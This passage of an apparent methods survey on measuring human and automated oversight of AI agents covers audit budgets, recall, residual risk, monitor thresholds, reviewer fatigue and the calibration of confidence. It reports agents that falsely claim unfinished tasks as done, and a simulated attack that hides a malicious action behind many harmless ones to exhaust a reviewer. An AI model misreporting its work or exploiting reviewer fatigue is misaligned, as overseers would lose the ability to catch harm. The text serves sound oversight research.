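Under the equal-width model, we set the threshold so that exactly 100 actions exceed it. For a d′ of 1.26, the threshold is 2.35 standard deviations above the average acceptable action. About 0.94% of the 9,950 acceptable actions, or 93, exceed it. The average misbehavior is 1.09 standard deviations below the threshold, so about 14% of the 50 misbehaviors, or 7, exceed it. For a d′ of 1.77, the threshold is almost the same, at 2.38, but about 14 misbehaviors exceed it.

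The same calculation works for other budgets:

| Audits | Random choice | d′ = 1.26 | d′ = 1.77 | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 25 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 7 | 14 | 50 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 17 | 27 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 24 | 34 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 33 | 41 | 50 |

With 100 audits, the better ranking catches twice as many misbehaviors as the worse one, and about 27 times as many as random choice. With 2,000 audits, it catches only a quarter more than the worse one. The twofold difference at 100 audits isn't apparent from the two AUCs, 0.81 and 0.90.

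These numbers are illustrative and do not predict what auditors would achieve. To rank all 10,000 actions, an overseer would have to look at all of them, which the audit budget doesn't allow. In practice the ranking would have to come from a faster method, such as an automatic monitor or a quick skim. The table also counts every selected misbehavior as caught. If the auditors recognized 76% of the misbehaviors they opened, the ledger group's hit rate, they would catch about 10 of the 14.

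The model's estimates are also most uncertain at the low false-alarm rates on which the example most depends. A budget of 100 audits corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 1%, but the approval study had only 120 acceptable requests per interface, so a single refusal gives a rate of 0.8%. The data therefore provide almost no information about which harmless actions would look suspicious enough to fall in the top 1%.

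### Why yes/no verdicts are not enough

Yes/no verdicts sort items into two piles without ranking the items in either one. At the rates in the approval study, the conventional group would flag about 852 of the 10,000 actions, and about 22 of those would be misbehavior. The team can audit only 100 of the flagged actions, and without further information it has to pick them at random. It would then catch between two and three misbehaviors, compared with seven from a full ranking.

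The ledger group would flag about 1,448 actions, including 38 misbehaviors, and a random 100 of those actions would also contain between two and three misbehaviors on average. With yes/no verdicts, the two interfaces look equally useful at this budget, but the model predicts that with a ranking, one would catch twice as many misbehaviors as the other.

Yes/no verdicts yield a single pair of rates, which gives recall at the audit budget directly only if the number of flags matches that budget. Otherwise the researcher needs either graded suspicion ratings or a model, such as the equal-width model, to estimate it. Gulati and Wunder make the same point about model judges and rank answers by the judge's probability instead of its verdict. For people, a five-point scale helps but may still be too coarse. If 300 actions receive the most suspicious rating and the team can audit only 100, it still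 has to choose among them at random. A scale from 0 to 100 would leave fewer ties if people used more than a few of its values.

### What remains among the items nobody reviewed

A manager may care less about recall than about the actions that went through without review. How many of them are bad? If R is recall at budget, Gulati and Wunder show that

Risk among unreviewed items = p × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

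The formula divides the share of all items that are misbehaviors the ranking left out, p × (1 − R), by the share that went unreviewed, 1 − b. In the example, a d′ of 1.26 gives a recall of 14%, so the risk is 0.5% × 0.86 / 0.99, or 0.43%. Direct counting gives the same answer, since 43 of the 50 misbehaviors remain among the 9,900 unreviewed actions. With a d′ of 1.77, 36 remain and the risk is 0.36%. With random auditing, the risk stays at 0.5%.

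Low prevalence makes residual risk look reassuring, as it does accuracy. In the first case, more than 99.5% of unreviewed actions were acceptable, although the team had missed 43 of the 50 misbehaviors. Recall and residual risk can each be calculated from the other once p and b are known, so they don't count as separate evidence. The formula also leaves out misbehaviors that a reviewer opened and wrongly approved, so these must be added to count everything that got through.

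In a real deployment, nobody knows p, so nobody can know recall without checking interactions the monitor did not flag. OpenAI said its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, according to IT Brief UK. This is encouraging but only a partial check, because employees can report only what they notice, and misbehavior that people notice unaided may be the easiest kind to detect.

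A random sample of the unreviewed items would be a fairer check, but it would have to be large. Grossman and Cormack complain that lawyers rely on samples of 385 documents because these supposedly have a margin of error of five percentage points. In the example, 385 unreviewed actions would contain one or two misbehaviors on average, and often none. A five-point margin is too wide for measuring a risk of 0.43%.

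Review queues with the same recall can also differ greatly in how many of their errors are easy to correct. Park and colleagues compared ranking answers by risk with ranking them by "review value", which also considers how serious an error is and how easily someone could correct it from the available evidence. Both methods selected nearly 40% of the wrong answers, but only about 43 of the errors selected by risk could be corrected mechanically from the evidence, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value. Ranking by review value achieved this by favoring errors such as a wrong number, which a reviewer can replace with the figure from a table. In a breakdown of one run, it selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. The errors were artificial and no human reviewers took part, so the study does not show what people would correct.

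### Can a simple classifier choose better than a model judge?

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task that it has not finished. For instance, an airline agent may tell a customer that a refund has been processed when the database contains no record of it. The main data came from 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. The state of the database showed whether each task had been done.

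Two kinds of system ranked conversations for review. One was a simple classifier trained on labeled conversations, which relied on how often words and pairs of words appeared. The other was a language model asked to judge whether the agent had succeeded. The table compares the classifier with the best of the model judges:

| Share of conversations reviewed | False successes caught by classifier | False successes caught by best model judge |
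|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% |

Advani concludes that the classifier recovers four to eight times as many false successes for the same amount of human review. The judges seem to have taken confident language as a sign that the task was complete, and false successes are full of it.

The comparison is less even than it looks, because the two systems did not face the same mix of conversations. Advani also reports the positive predictive value of each system's selections, which reveals the prevalence in each test:

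p = positive predictive value × b / R

At a 10% audit budget, half of the classifier's selections were false successes, which implies a prevalence of about 7%. For the judge, 58% were false successes, which implies a prevalence of about 45%. At that prevalence, even a perfect judge with a 10% budget could have caught only about 22% of the false successes.

The judge's 13% hit rate came with a false-alarm rate of about 8%. At the same rates in the classifier's test, it would have caught roughly 13% after selecting 8% of the conversations and 16% after selecting 10%. The classifier's 72% is still more than four times as high.

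A second problem, which may matter more, is that the classifier's recall figures seem to come from a test in which the same tasks could appear in both the training and the test data. Advani reports an AUC of about 0.94 for that test, and under the equal-width model this fits the classifier's recall at 5% and 10% budgets. On tasks the classifier had not seen, its AUC was about 0.83, which would correspond to a recall of about 45% at a 10% budget. That would still be nearly three times the judge's corrected figure. When Advani trained a classifier on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUC fell to about 0.7.

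The classifier is probably the better choice for a company that has labeled examples of its own agents' failures, though its advantage is smaller than the headline result suggests. The study did not measure how many false successes people would catch in the selected conversations, because its "human review" is only a cutoff in a ranking. Reviewers who read those conversations might trust a confident closing message as much as the model judges did.

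### When escalating more catches less

A larger budget gives the routing step a chance to find more misbehavior, but it may not increase end-to-end detection, because reviewers with more items may check each one less carefully. In the example with a d′ of 1.77, going from 100 to 500 audits roughly doubles the number of misbehaviors selected, from 14 to 27, but detection does not increase if the reviewers' hit rate halves. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 audits raises the number only from 34 to 41, so a fall of about one sixth in the hit rate would cancel the gain.

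Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this problem for agents that run commands on a computer. A guard, made of fixed rules and a language model, gives each action a risk score and either allows it or escalates it to a person. Turan measured the guard's errors on 125 deliberately difficult actions, labeled by hand as safe, in need of approval, or forbidden. To avoid allowing any dangerous action, the guard had to escalate nearly every safe one too. Turan also measured agreement about which actions were risky, but the reviewers were three language-model personas, not people.

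Turan simulated the human reviewer. The simulated person catches every dangerous action for the first C reviews, where C is their capacity. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. Combining this assumption with the guard's measured scores gives the following results:

| Capacity (reviews) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
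|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, escalating everything lets more danger through than escalating about two thirds or three quarters of the actions. Turan says this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. A reviewer who tired more slowly, or recovered after a break, might do best when everything is escalated.

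An attacker could also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. In a second simulation, one malicious action arrives after a series of harmless ones. If the guard escalates 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions push a reviewer with a capacity of 25 well past that limit, and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the guard escalates only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions. The simulation assumes that the guard escalates the malicious action itself, which a more permissive guard is less likely to do.

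The simulation applies fatigue only to dangerous actions, so it does not show whether fatigue raises the criterion or lowers sensitivity. Measuring hit and false-alarm rates early and late in a real shift would show which happens.

Some evidence from outside the simulation suggests that selective escalation can help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on hidden misbehavior in which escalating selected cases to people raised the hit rate by about 15% over human oversight of every case, at a 1% false-alarm rate. It warns that the gain comes from one comparison at one threshold. The result fits Turan's argument but does not show that fatigue was the reason.

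### Fixing the false-alarm rate instead

A false-alarm budget caps the share of acceptable items that a monitor may flag. Some monitors instead have an audit budget, which caps the total number of items they may flag. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from the same data.

Researchers recorded an agent attempting 361 tasks on a desktop computer. It completed 290 and failed 71, but claimed success in 64 of the failures. Their monitor, CURA, checks for signs of trouble such as unusually long output, unexpected screens and phrases like "going in circles". At each step it adds the new evidence to a running total, subtracts a small constant, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

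Kumar and colleagues set that threshold using only successful runs. For a false-alarm budget of 10%, the procedure gives 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than 10%, provided that future successful runs resemble those used to set it. There is no such guarantee for the share of failures caught. Kumar and colleagues also ranked finished runs by a separate risk score and looked at the riskiest 10% and 20%, which is an audit budget. Converted to counts, the results are:

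| Limit | Runs flagged | Failures caught (of 71) | False alarms (of 290) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of at most 5% | 27 | 20 | 7 |
| False-alarm rate of at most 10% | 49 | 30 | 19 |
| False-alarm rate of at most 20% | 89 | 43 | 46 |
| Riskiest 10% of runs | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Riskiest 20% of runs | 72 | 37 | 35 |

The first three rows are not directly comparable with the last two, because the alarm has to go off during a run, while the risk score uses the whole run. At the 10% false-alarm budget, half of the alarms came at least 31 steps before the end, early enough for someone to intervene. In this study, a stronger language model filled that role, not a person.

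Under a false-alarm budget, the reviewers' workload depends on how many items there are and how many are bad. If CURA kept the rates in the second row for 10,000 runs with 50 failures, it would raise about 678 alarms, 21 of them for real failures. A team with time for 100 audits could not check them all. Under an audit budget, the team would always have 100 runs to check, but on a day with no failures all 100 would be false alarms.

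A rise in false alarms is also easier to miss with an audit budget than with a false-alarm budget. Kumar and colleagues applied the same monitor and threshold to runs planned by a stronger model, and the false-alarm rate tripled. A team with a false-alarm budget would notice the extra alarms, but a team with an audit budget would still receive its usual number of cases and might not notice that harmless runs had replaced some of the failures.

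An audit budget suits cases where reviewers' time is scarce. A false-alarm budget makes more sense when each false alarm hurts someone, for example by stopping an agent in the middle of legitimate work. It then matters whether the false-alarm rate counts individual tool calls or whole episodes of work. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested an automatic monitor with a threshold that flagged 5% of an agent's harmless tool calls. Because an agent makes many calls in one episode, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. A reviewer who checked each flagged call would read about one harmless call in 20, but if each flag stopped the agent, more than half of all episodes would be halted.

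## How should overseers' confidence be reported?

Ranking items by suspicion takes more than a yes or no from each overseer, so many studies also ask people how confident they are. They may ask "How likely is it that this is misbehavior?", which is about the item, or "How sure are you of your verdict?", which is about the overseer's chance of being right. Researchers tend to call both answers "confidence", although the two numbers can differ widely.

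Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that a file contains raw invoice rows. If they approve the request, they should be 90% confident that they are right. If they deny it because a leak would be so harmful, they should be only 10% confident, since a denial is right only when the request is a violation. But an overseer who has just denied a request is unlikely to say "10%" and may well say "95%", meaning that denying it was sensible. A researcher who reads this as their chance of being right will wrongly judge a careful person to be extremely overconfident.

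The wording of the confidence question therefore matters. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had people decide whether an agent's answer was correct and then asked, "How confident are you in your previous answer?" For missed errors, their summary reports higher confidence "in the agent's correctness". Confidence in one's own answer and confidence in the agent's correctness are the same when a person misses an error, because the person has answered that the agent was correct, but they are opposites when the person catches it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers rated how confident they were that their final solution met all the requirements. That rating is about the item, but after the programmer has had a chance to repair it.

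Each question also needs its own analysis. Overseers' estimates of the probability of misbehavior show how well they can tell bad work from good, and these estimates can supply the points of an ROC curve. Their confidence in a verdict shows how well they can tell their right verdicts from their wrong ones, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity.

### What each measure misses

Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. To draw a calibration curve, a researcher groups verdicts by stated confidence and plots the share of correct verdicts in each group. A calibrated overseer's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident one's lie below it.

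Three invented reviewers show what the main measures pick up. Each gives 100 verdicts and gets 72 right:

- Ruth is 90% sure of 60 verdicts, of which 48 are right, and 60% sure of the other 40, of which 24 are right.
- Omar is 72% sure every time.
- Lena is 60% sure whenever she is right and 50% sure whenever she is wrong.

| | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
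| Ruth | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| Omar | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| Lena | 0.43 | 0.185 | 1.00 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |share right − stated confidence|

Ruth has no gap at 60% and a gap of ten points at 90%, which gives 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06. Omar's score is perfect, yet his confidence is useless for deciding which of his verdicts to double-check. The formula also ignores the sign of each gap, so an overconfident reviewer and an underconfident one can get the same score. It is also noisy in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated person is 80% sure of each of 20 verdicts, the share they get right will differ from 80% by about seven points on average, by chance alone.

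The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where a right verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. When Ruth is 90% sure and right, she adds 0.01 to the sum, and when she is 90% sure and wrong, she adds 0.81. The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so despite its name, lower is better. For Ruth it is 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.006. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups. Ruth is right 80% of the time in one group and 60% in the other, against 72% overall, so her resolution is 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0096. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, a, and equals a(1 − a), or 0.2016 for all three reviewers. Ruth's score is therefore 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198. The split is exact if every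 distinct confidence level has its own group, but only approximate if a researcher combines nearby levels.

The uncertainty term makes up nearly all of Ruth's Brier score. A single Brier score therefore doesn't show whether an overseer's confidence is honest, informative or neither, and it falls whenever the overseer gets more verdicts right.

The AUC of confidence is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It uses only the order of the ratings, so Lena scores a perfect 1, although anyone who took her numbers literally would think she was barely better than a coin toss. This AUC tends to rise with d′, because people who see a clearer difference between good and bad work have more to base their confidence on.

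Meta-d′ is meant to remove that advantage. It is the d′ an overseer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings if those ratings were based on all the evidence behind the verdict. For example, an overseer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold might report high confidence whenever an item lies more than one standard deviation from that threshold. The equal-width model then predicts high confidence on 59% of hits and 14% of false alarms. If the observed figures are 59% and 31%, an ideal overseer with a d′ of about 1.2 would produce them. Meta-d′ is therefore about 1.2 and its ratio to d′ is about 0.6, meaning that some of the evidence behind the verdict did not inform the confidence rating.

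Like the AUC, meta-d′ doesn't use the numerical values of the ratings, so adding 20 points to every rating would leave it unchanged. Estimating it also requires many errors. Volunteers in the approval study made 12 decisions each, so most of them can't have made enough errors for an individual meta-d′ to be meaningful.

### A Brier score follows accuracy

Hossain and colleagues report a Brier score for confidence with each of their four approval interfaces. It fell from .210 with the conventional prompt to .143 with the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which looks like a large improvement in people's self-knowledge. But accuracy rose too. The last two columns below are not in the study. They follow from its accuracy figures, and compare each group with an imaginary person who gave the group's overall accuracy as their confidence every time:

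| Interface | Accuracy | Brier score | Score of the constant | Gain over the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 68.3% | .210 | .216 | 3% |
| Action-grounded prompt | 73.3% | .187 | .196 | 4% |
| Chronological log | 77.5% | .164 | .174 | 6% |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 80.8% | .143 | .155 | 8% |

The constant's score falls by .061 between the first row and the last, about nine tenths of the fall in the groups' own scores. The ledger group's confidence may have been somewhat more informative, but most of the improvement in its score counts the rise in accuracy a second time. The same applies to Hossain and colleagues' claim that confidence was "better calibrated" with the ledger than with the log. From the log to the ledger, the Brier score fell by .021 and the constant's score fell by .019. They give no intervals for the Brier scores, so chance could explain the remaining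 difference.

The 8% gain should be judged against the largest gain possible, which is also small. Under the equal-width model, an overseer with the ledger group's d′ of 1.77 who always knew their exact chance of being right would score about .131, a gain of 15%. With the conventional group's d′ of 1.26, the best possible score is about .176, a gain of 19%. The ledger group therefore got about half of the gain that its evidence allowed, and the conventional group about a sixth. The comparison also favors the constant, because it is set using accuracy that real people don't know in advance.

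All of this assumes that the Brier score compares confidence in the verdict with whether the verdict was right, but Hossain and colleagues don't print the formula. If people instead stated the chance that each request was a violation, the fair comparison would be with somebody who always said "50%" and scored .25, and the gains would be 16% and 43%. Readers can't judge the size of a gain without knowing which question people answered.

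### Calibration at one prevalence is miscalibration at another

Suppose that half of the items in a study are misbehavior and that an overseer's estimates are perfectly calibrated, so 80% of the items they call "80% likely to be misbehavior" are misbehavior. If the overseer then works where only 1% of items are misbehavior and judges them exactly as before, only about 4% of the items they call "80% likely" will be misbehavior.

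It is easiest to work with odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. In the study, the odds before anyone looked at an item were even, so the whole factor of 4 came from the evidence. At 1% prevalence the starting odds are 1 to 99, and the same evidence raises them to 4 to 99, which is a probability of about 4%. In general,

New odds = old odds × (prevalence odds at work / prevalence odds in the study)

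| Calibrated estimate in a half-and-half study | True chance at 10% prevalence | True chance at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 80% | 31% | 4% |
| 95% | 68% | 16% |
| 99% | 92% | 50% |

At 1% prevalence, a team that escalated items rated 80%, expecting four in five to be real, would find that only one in 25 was. Approvals go wrong in the other direction, because someone who was rightly 80% sure in the study that an item was acceptable should be 99.7% sure at this prevalence. The change in prevalence alone makes the same person far too confident when they object and not confident enough when they approve.

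People may adjust their confidence if they know how rare misbehavior is, but an auditor who seldom learns whether a verdict was right has little basis for doing so. If the rates of misbehavior among the test cases and in real use are both known, the correction is simple arithmetic. An organization that plants extra misbehavior among its test cases to reduce misses, as Epping and colleagues did with cancerous cells, would need to convert any probabilities it collected before anyone relied on them. The conversion assumes that real misbehavior looks like the planted kind, and it can't fix estimates that were poorly calibrated in the study.

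Low prevalence makes Brier scores, like accuracy, look misleadingly good. If 1% of items are misbehavior, a person who rates every item "1% likely" scores .0099, which looks much better than the .143 in the approval study.

### Programmers who were sure of defective code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and visibly failed the supplied checks in two. In one silent-defect task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them and still passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

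The overseers resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43 they left in (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 when they handed it over. A second review of everything rated 3 or lower would have covered only nine of the 43.

The 79% includes four of the 43 defects that participants noticed but failed to fix, so it only approximates the share of misses made with high confidence. Among the 39 defects that nobody recognized, that share is between 77% and 87%, depending on how confident people were about the other four.

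A high figure could also mean that participants gave nearly everything a 4 or 5, so the comparison with resolved defects matters more. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones. Participants then saw how their first three solutions had performed. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94. The gap was small in both rounds, and the feedback did not detectably widen it.

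An overall calibration figure could have hidden the problem. If participants left all the correct code correct and repaired every visible failure, 171 of the 214 recorded solutions, or 80%, met the requirements. Someone who reported 80% confidence in every solution would look perfectly calibrated despite being equally confident in the defective programs and the correct ones.

Checking for defects seems to have failed at several points. In 65 of the 71 cases, people went beyond the supplied checks, for example by asking the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they had the revealing output in front of them and didn't understand it. Doing some checking may be enough to make people feel sure, whether or not the check could have found anything.

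Another question, which asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, better distinguished the defects they resolved from those they didn't. The average ratings were 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for unresolved ones. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect but left another in rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally called themselves thorough did not spend more time or run more tests than others. Participants also spent longer on the defects they resolved, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 for those they didn't.

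A visible failure may sharpen people's attention for a while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the difference is barely significant (p = .046). Resolution rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, though the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. Overall, participants resolved silent defects at about the same rate after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). The pattern is plausible because one success could easily restore someone's trust, but showing that scrutiny fades that fast would take a larger experiment.

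### Faster checking and false confidence

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether a better display of an agent's work would help people find its errors. The agent had searched the web to answer questions, and half of its answers were wrong. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged finished runs using two displays. The ordinary display listed the agent's steps with screenshots. The new one added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. It also marked whether the agent had met each requirement, but these marks were based on the agent's own reasoning, so a green check mark could be wrong.

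Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%. We can work out the counts behind this rise from the published averages and spreads, and show them in a table. Confidence is rated on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Count, ordinary display | Confidence, ordinary display | Count, new display | Confidence, new display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit (wrong answer rejected) | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Miss (wrong answer accepted) | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
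| False alarm (right answer rejected) | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | none |
| Correct rejection (right answer accepted) | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |

People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary display, people were much surer of the right answers they accepted (5.05) than of the wrong ones (3.64), so a manager could have used confidence to decide which accepted answers to recheck. With the new display the difference disappeared, and people were if anything slightly surer of the wrong answers they accepted (4.82) than of the right ones (4.71).

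The rise in confidence in missed errors is based on 11 misses per display. Its effect size is 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 1.88, so it could be anything from negligible to very large. People also seemed to catch errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks contributed to the false confidence. The approval study's ledger may have avoided this problem because it included no verdict on whether a request broke the rule.

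### Judges of debates

Debate experiments offer some of the most detailed data on human confidence. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked human judges about science-fiction stories they had not read. In some sessions, two human debaters who knew the story argued for rival answers. In others, one adviser argued for a single answer, which was correct half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after hearing one adviser.

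The judges divided 100% between the two answers, so it was clear what their confidence referred to. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the share they had put on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Under this rule, judges get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a judge believes that one answer is 70% likely, stating 70% gives an expected score of −0.88, before the penalty. Stating 95% gives −1.35, because the large loss when the judge is wrong outweighs the small gain when they are right. The Brier score has the same property, so a study can use either one.

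Judges of debates were fairly well calibrated overall, though overconfident when they were most sure. They had the unusual advantage of seeing the correct answer after every session. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Khan and colleagues had language models do the debating in 2024, human judges reached up to 88% accuracy on similar reading questions.

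Rahman and colleagues moved on to a harder case, people with strong prior opinions. Their judges held either mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19. Each judge called a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, then questioned either two debating models or a single adviser, and then answered again. Each method had 448 sessions. As in the approval study, the last two columns come from comparing the published Brier scores with a constant:

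| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score of the constant | Gain over the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | .272 | .233 | −17% |
| After debate | 70.1% | .231 | .210 | −10% |
| Before a single adviser | 61.4% | .266 | .237 | −12% |
| After a single adviser | 60.0% | .335 | .240 | −40% |

All four scores are worse than the constant's. Debate improved the Brier score by .041, and better accuracy alone would have produced a little over half of that improvement. The single adviser worsened the score by .069, almost all of it because of worse confidence, since accuracy hardly changed. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after, the single adviser raised confidence about twice as much as debate did.

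Overconfidence at the top of the scale is one reason people score worse than a constant even before hearing any argument, but the bottom of the scale is probably another. Judges who gave an initial confidence between 0 and 40 were right about half the time (57% in the debate sessions and 49% in the others, inferred from the published rates at which they changed their answers). In a choice between true and false, a person who believes they are only 20% likely to be right should switch answers, so these judges evidently meant "I'm guessing". A guesser who says 50% has an expected Brier score of .25, while one who says 20% has an expected score of .34, so part of the apparent miscalibration is a disagreement about what the scale means. Labeling the bottom of the scale "50%, pure guess" would prevent this.

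Another weakness of the comparison between the two methods is that the debate judges were a selected group who already had practice. Rahman and colleagues ran the single-adviser sessions first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully. The changes within each method are therefore safer evidence than the differences between methods.

A newer experiment with different people in each condition supports the same conclusion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analyzed 507 participants, each of whom judged one question about a technology such as 3D bioprinting. Among the 80 who heard a single adviser, average confidence rose from 57.4 to 73.4 while accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among the 92 who read a debate and then answered the same question again, confidence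 rose from 58.2 to 67.9 and accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. If the confidence ratings are read as percentages, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6 points to 25 with the adviser and shrank from 17 to 10 with debate.

Carro and colleagues also found that the most confident judgments after a debate were more accurate than the rest. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 made up 27.6% of the total, and 75.0% of them were right, compared with 61.3% of all judgments. The remaining judgments must therefore have been right about 56% of the time. Confidence was useful for sorting judgments, but in the most confident group it was too high by at least ten points. A study that reported only an AUC or only a calibration error would have shown just one of these results.

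Some participants then discussed the question in small groups. Their confidence rose again, from 65.8 to 71.1, but their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). A panel of reviewers who discuss a case may therefore become more confident without becoming more accurate. Weighting votes by confidence helped a little at most. In 72 groups of three that the researchers assembled afterwards, a simple majority was right in 45 and a confidence-weighted vote in 47.

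### What to report

Reports should first give the exact question and the labels on the scale, because no later analysis can recover them. Where people can manage it, it is most useful to ask for the probability that the item is misbehavior, on a scale from 0 to 100, and to record the decision to flag or approve separately. The chance that a verdict is right is then the stated probability for a flag, and 100% minus that probability for an approval. Recording the two separately also means that people who flag unlikely violations because a miss would do serious harm don't look confused. Asking "how sure are you?" still makes sense if the study is about self-knowledge, but the instructions should say that it means the chance of being right.

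Reports should give average confidence separately for hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, with the number of verdicts behind each average. The table for the agent-trace study does this, though producing it took some reconstruction. A single average for right verdicts and another for wrong ones would be less helpful, since flags and approvals lead to different actions. A manager needs to know whether a confident approval is safer than a hesitant one, which requires comparing confidence on misses with confidence on correct rejections.

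Researchers should report the share of misses made with high confidence separately, because sending doubtful cases to a second reviewer cannot catch these misses. They should set the cutoff for "high" before seeing the data and report the same share for correct rejections. If overseers are highly confident in 79% of misses and 95% of correct rejections, confidence still helps somewhat to distinguish the two. If the figures are 79% and 80%, it hardly helps.

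A Brier score should come with a skill score, which is the gain over a constant used in the tables above:

Skill = 1 − Brier score / [a(1 − a)]

Here a is the overseers' accuracy if they rated their confidence in their verdicts, or the prevalence of misbehavior if they estimated the chance of it. A score of zero means the overseers did no better than if they had given the same number every time. When overseers rate confidence in their verdicts, even a skilled one may be able to score only about 15%, so it helps to report that maximum next to the result.

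Pooled figures can also mislead when people differ in ability. If strong reviewers are confident and weak ones are hesitant, pooled confidence will predict who is right even if no individual can tell their own correct verdicts from their wrong ones. Pooled confidence then helps in choosing reviewers, but not in choosing which of a reviewer's verdicts to check. Comparing each person's ratings with their own average, as *Looks Fine to Me* did for thoroughness, separates differences within a reviewer from differences between reviewers.

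Finally, a calibration curve needs the number of verdicts at each point and the study's prevalence, so that readers can adjust the estimates to their own prevalence. If eight out of ten verdicts at "80% sure" are right, the point falls on the diagonal, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Confident misses would show up at the top of the curve, which in a small study may be based on only a few verdicts.

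## When do the assumptions behind these measures fail?

The d′ of 1.77 for people using the Cumulative Consent Ledger rests on four assumptions: suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, every request has one right verdict, people judge each request once, and the model would misbehave in the same way whoever was watching. Each can fail in real oversight. Some failures only distort d′ and are easy to correct, but others change what should count as a hit.

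### When misbehaviors vary more than acceptable work

Misbehaviors may vary more in how suspicious they look than acceptable items do, because some are blatant and others look entirely ordinary. If so, the misbehavior curve is wider than the curve for acceptable items, and d′ changes whenever the overseer moves the threshold, even if their ability to tell bad work from good stays the same.

Suppose acceptable items have an average suspicion of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while misbehaviors have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.25. The same overseer tries three thresholds:

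| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 0 | −2 | 2.0 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 79% | 16% | 0.8 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.77 |
| 0 | 95% | 50% | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.77 |

Only this person's threshold changed as they became more willing to object, but a researcher who looked only at d′ would conclude that they got worse at detection.

If both distributions are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) turns the ROC curve into a straight line. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation for acceptable items divided by that for misbehaviors. Between the first and last rows, z(F) rises by 2 but z(H) rises by only 1.6, so the slope is 0.8, and the standard deviation for misbehaviors is 1.25 times that for acceptable items. Equal standard deviations would give a slope of 1, and a slope above 1 would mean that acceptable items vary more.

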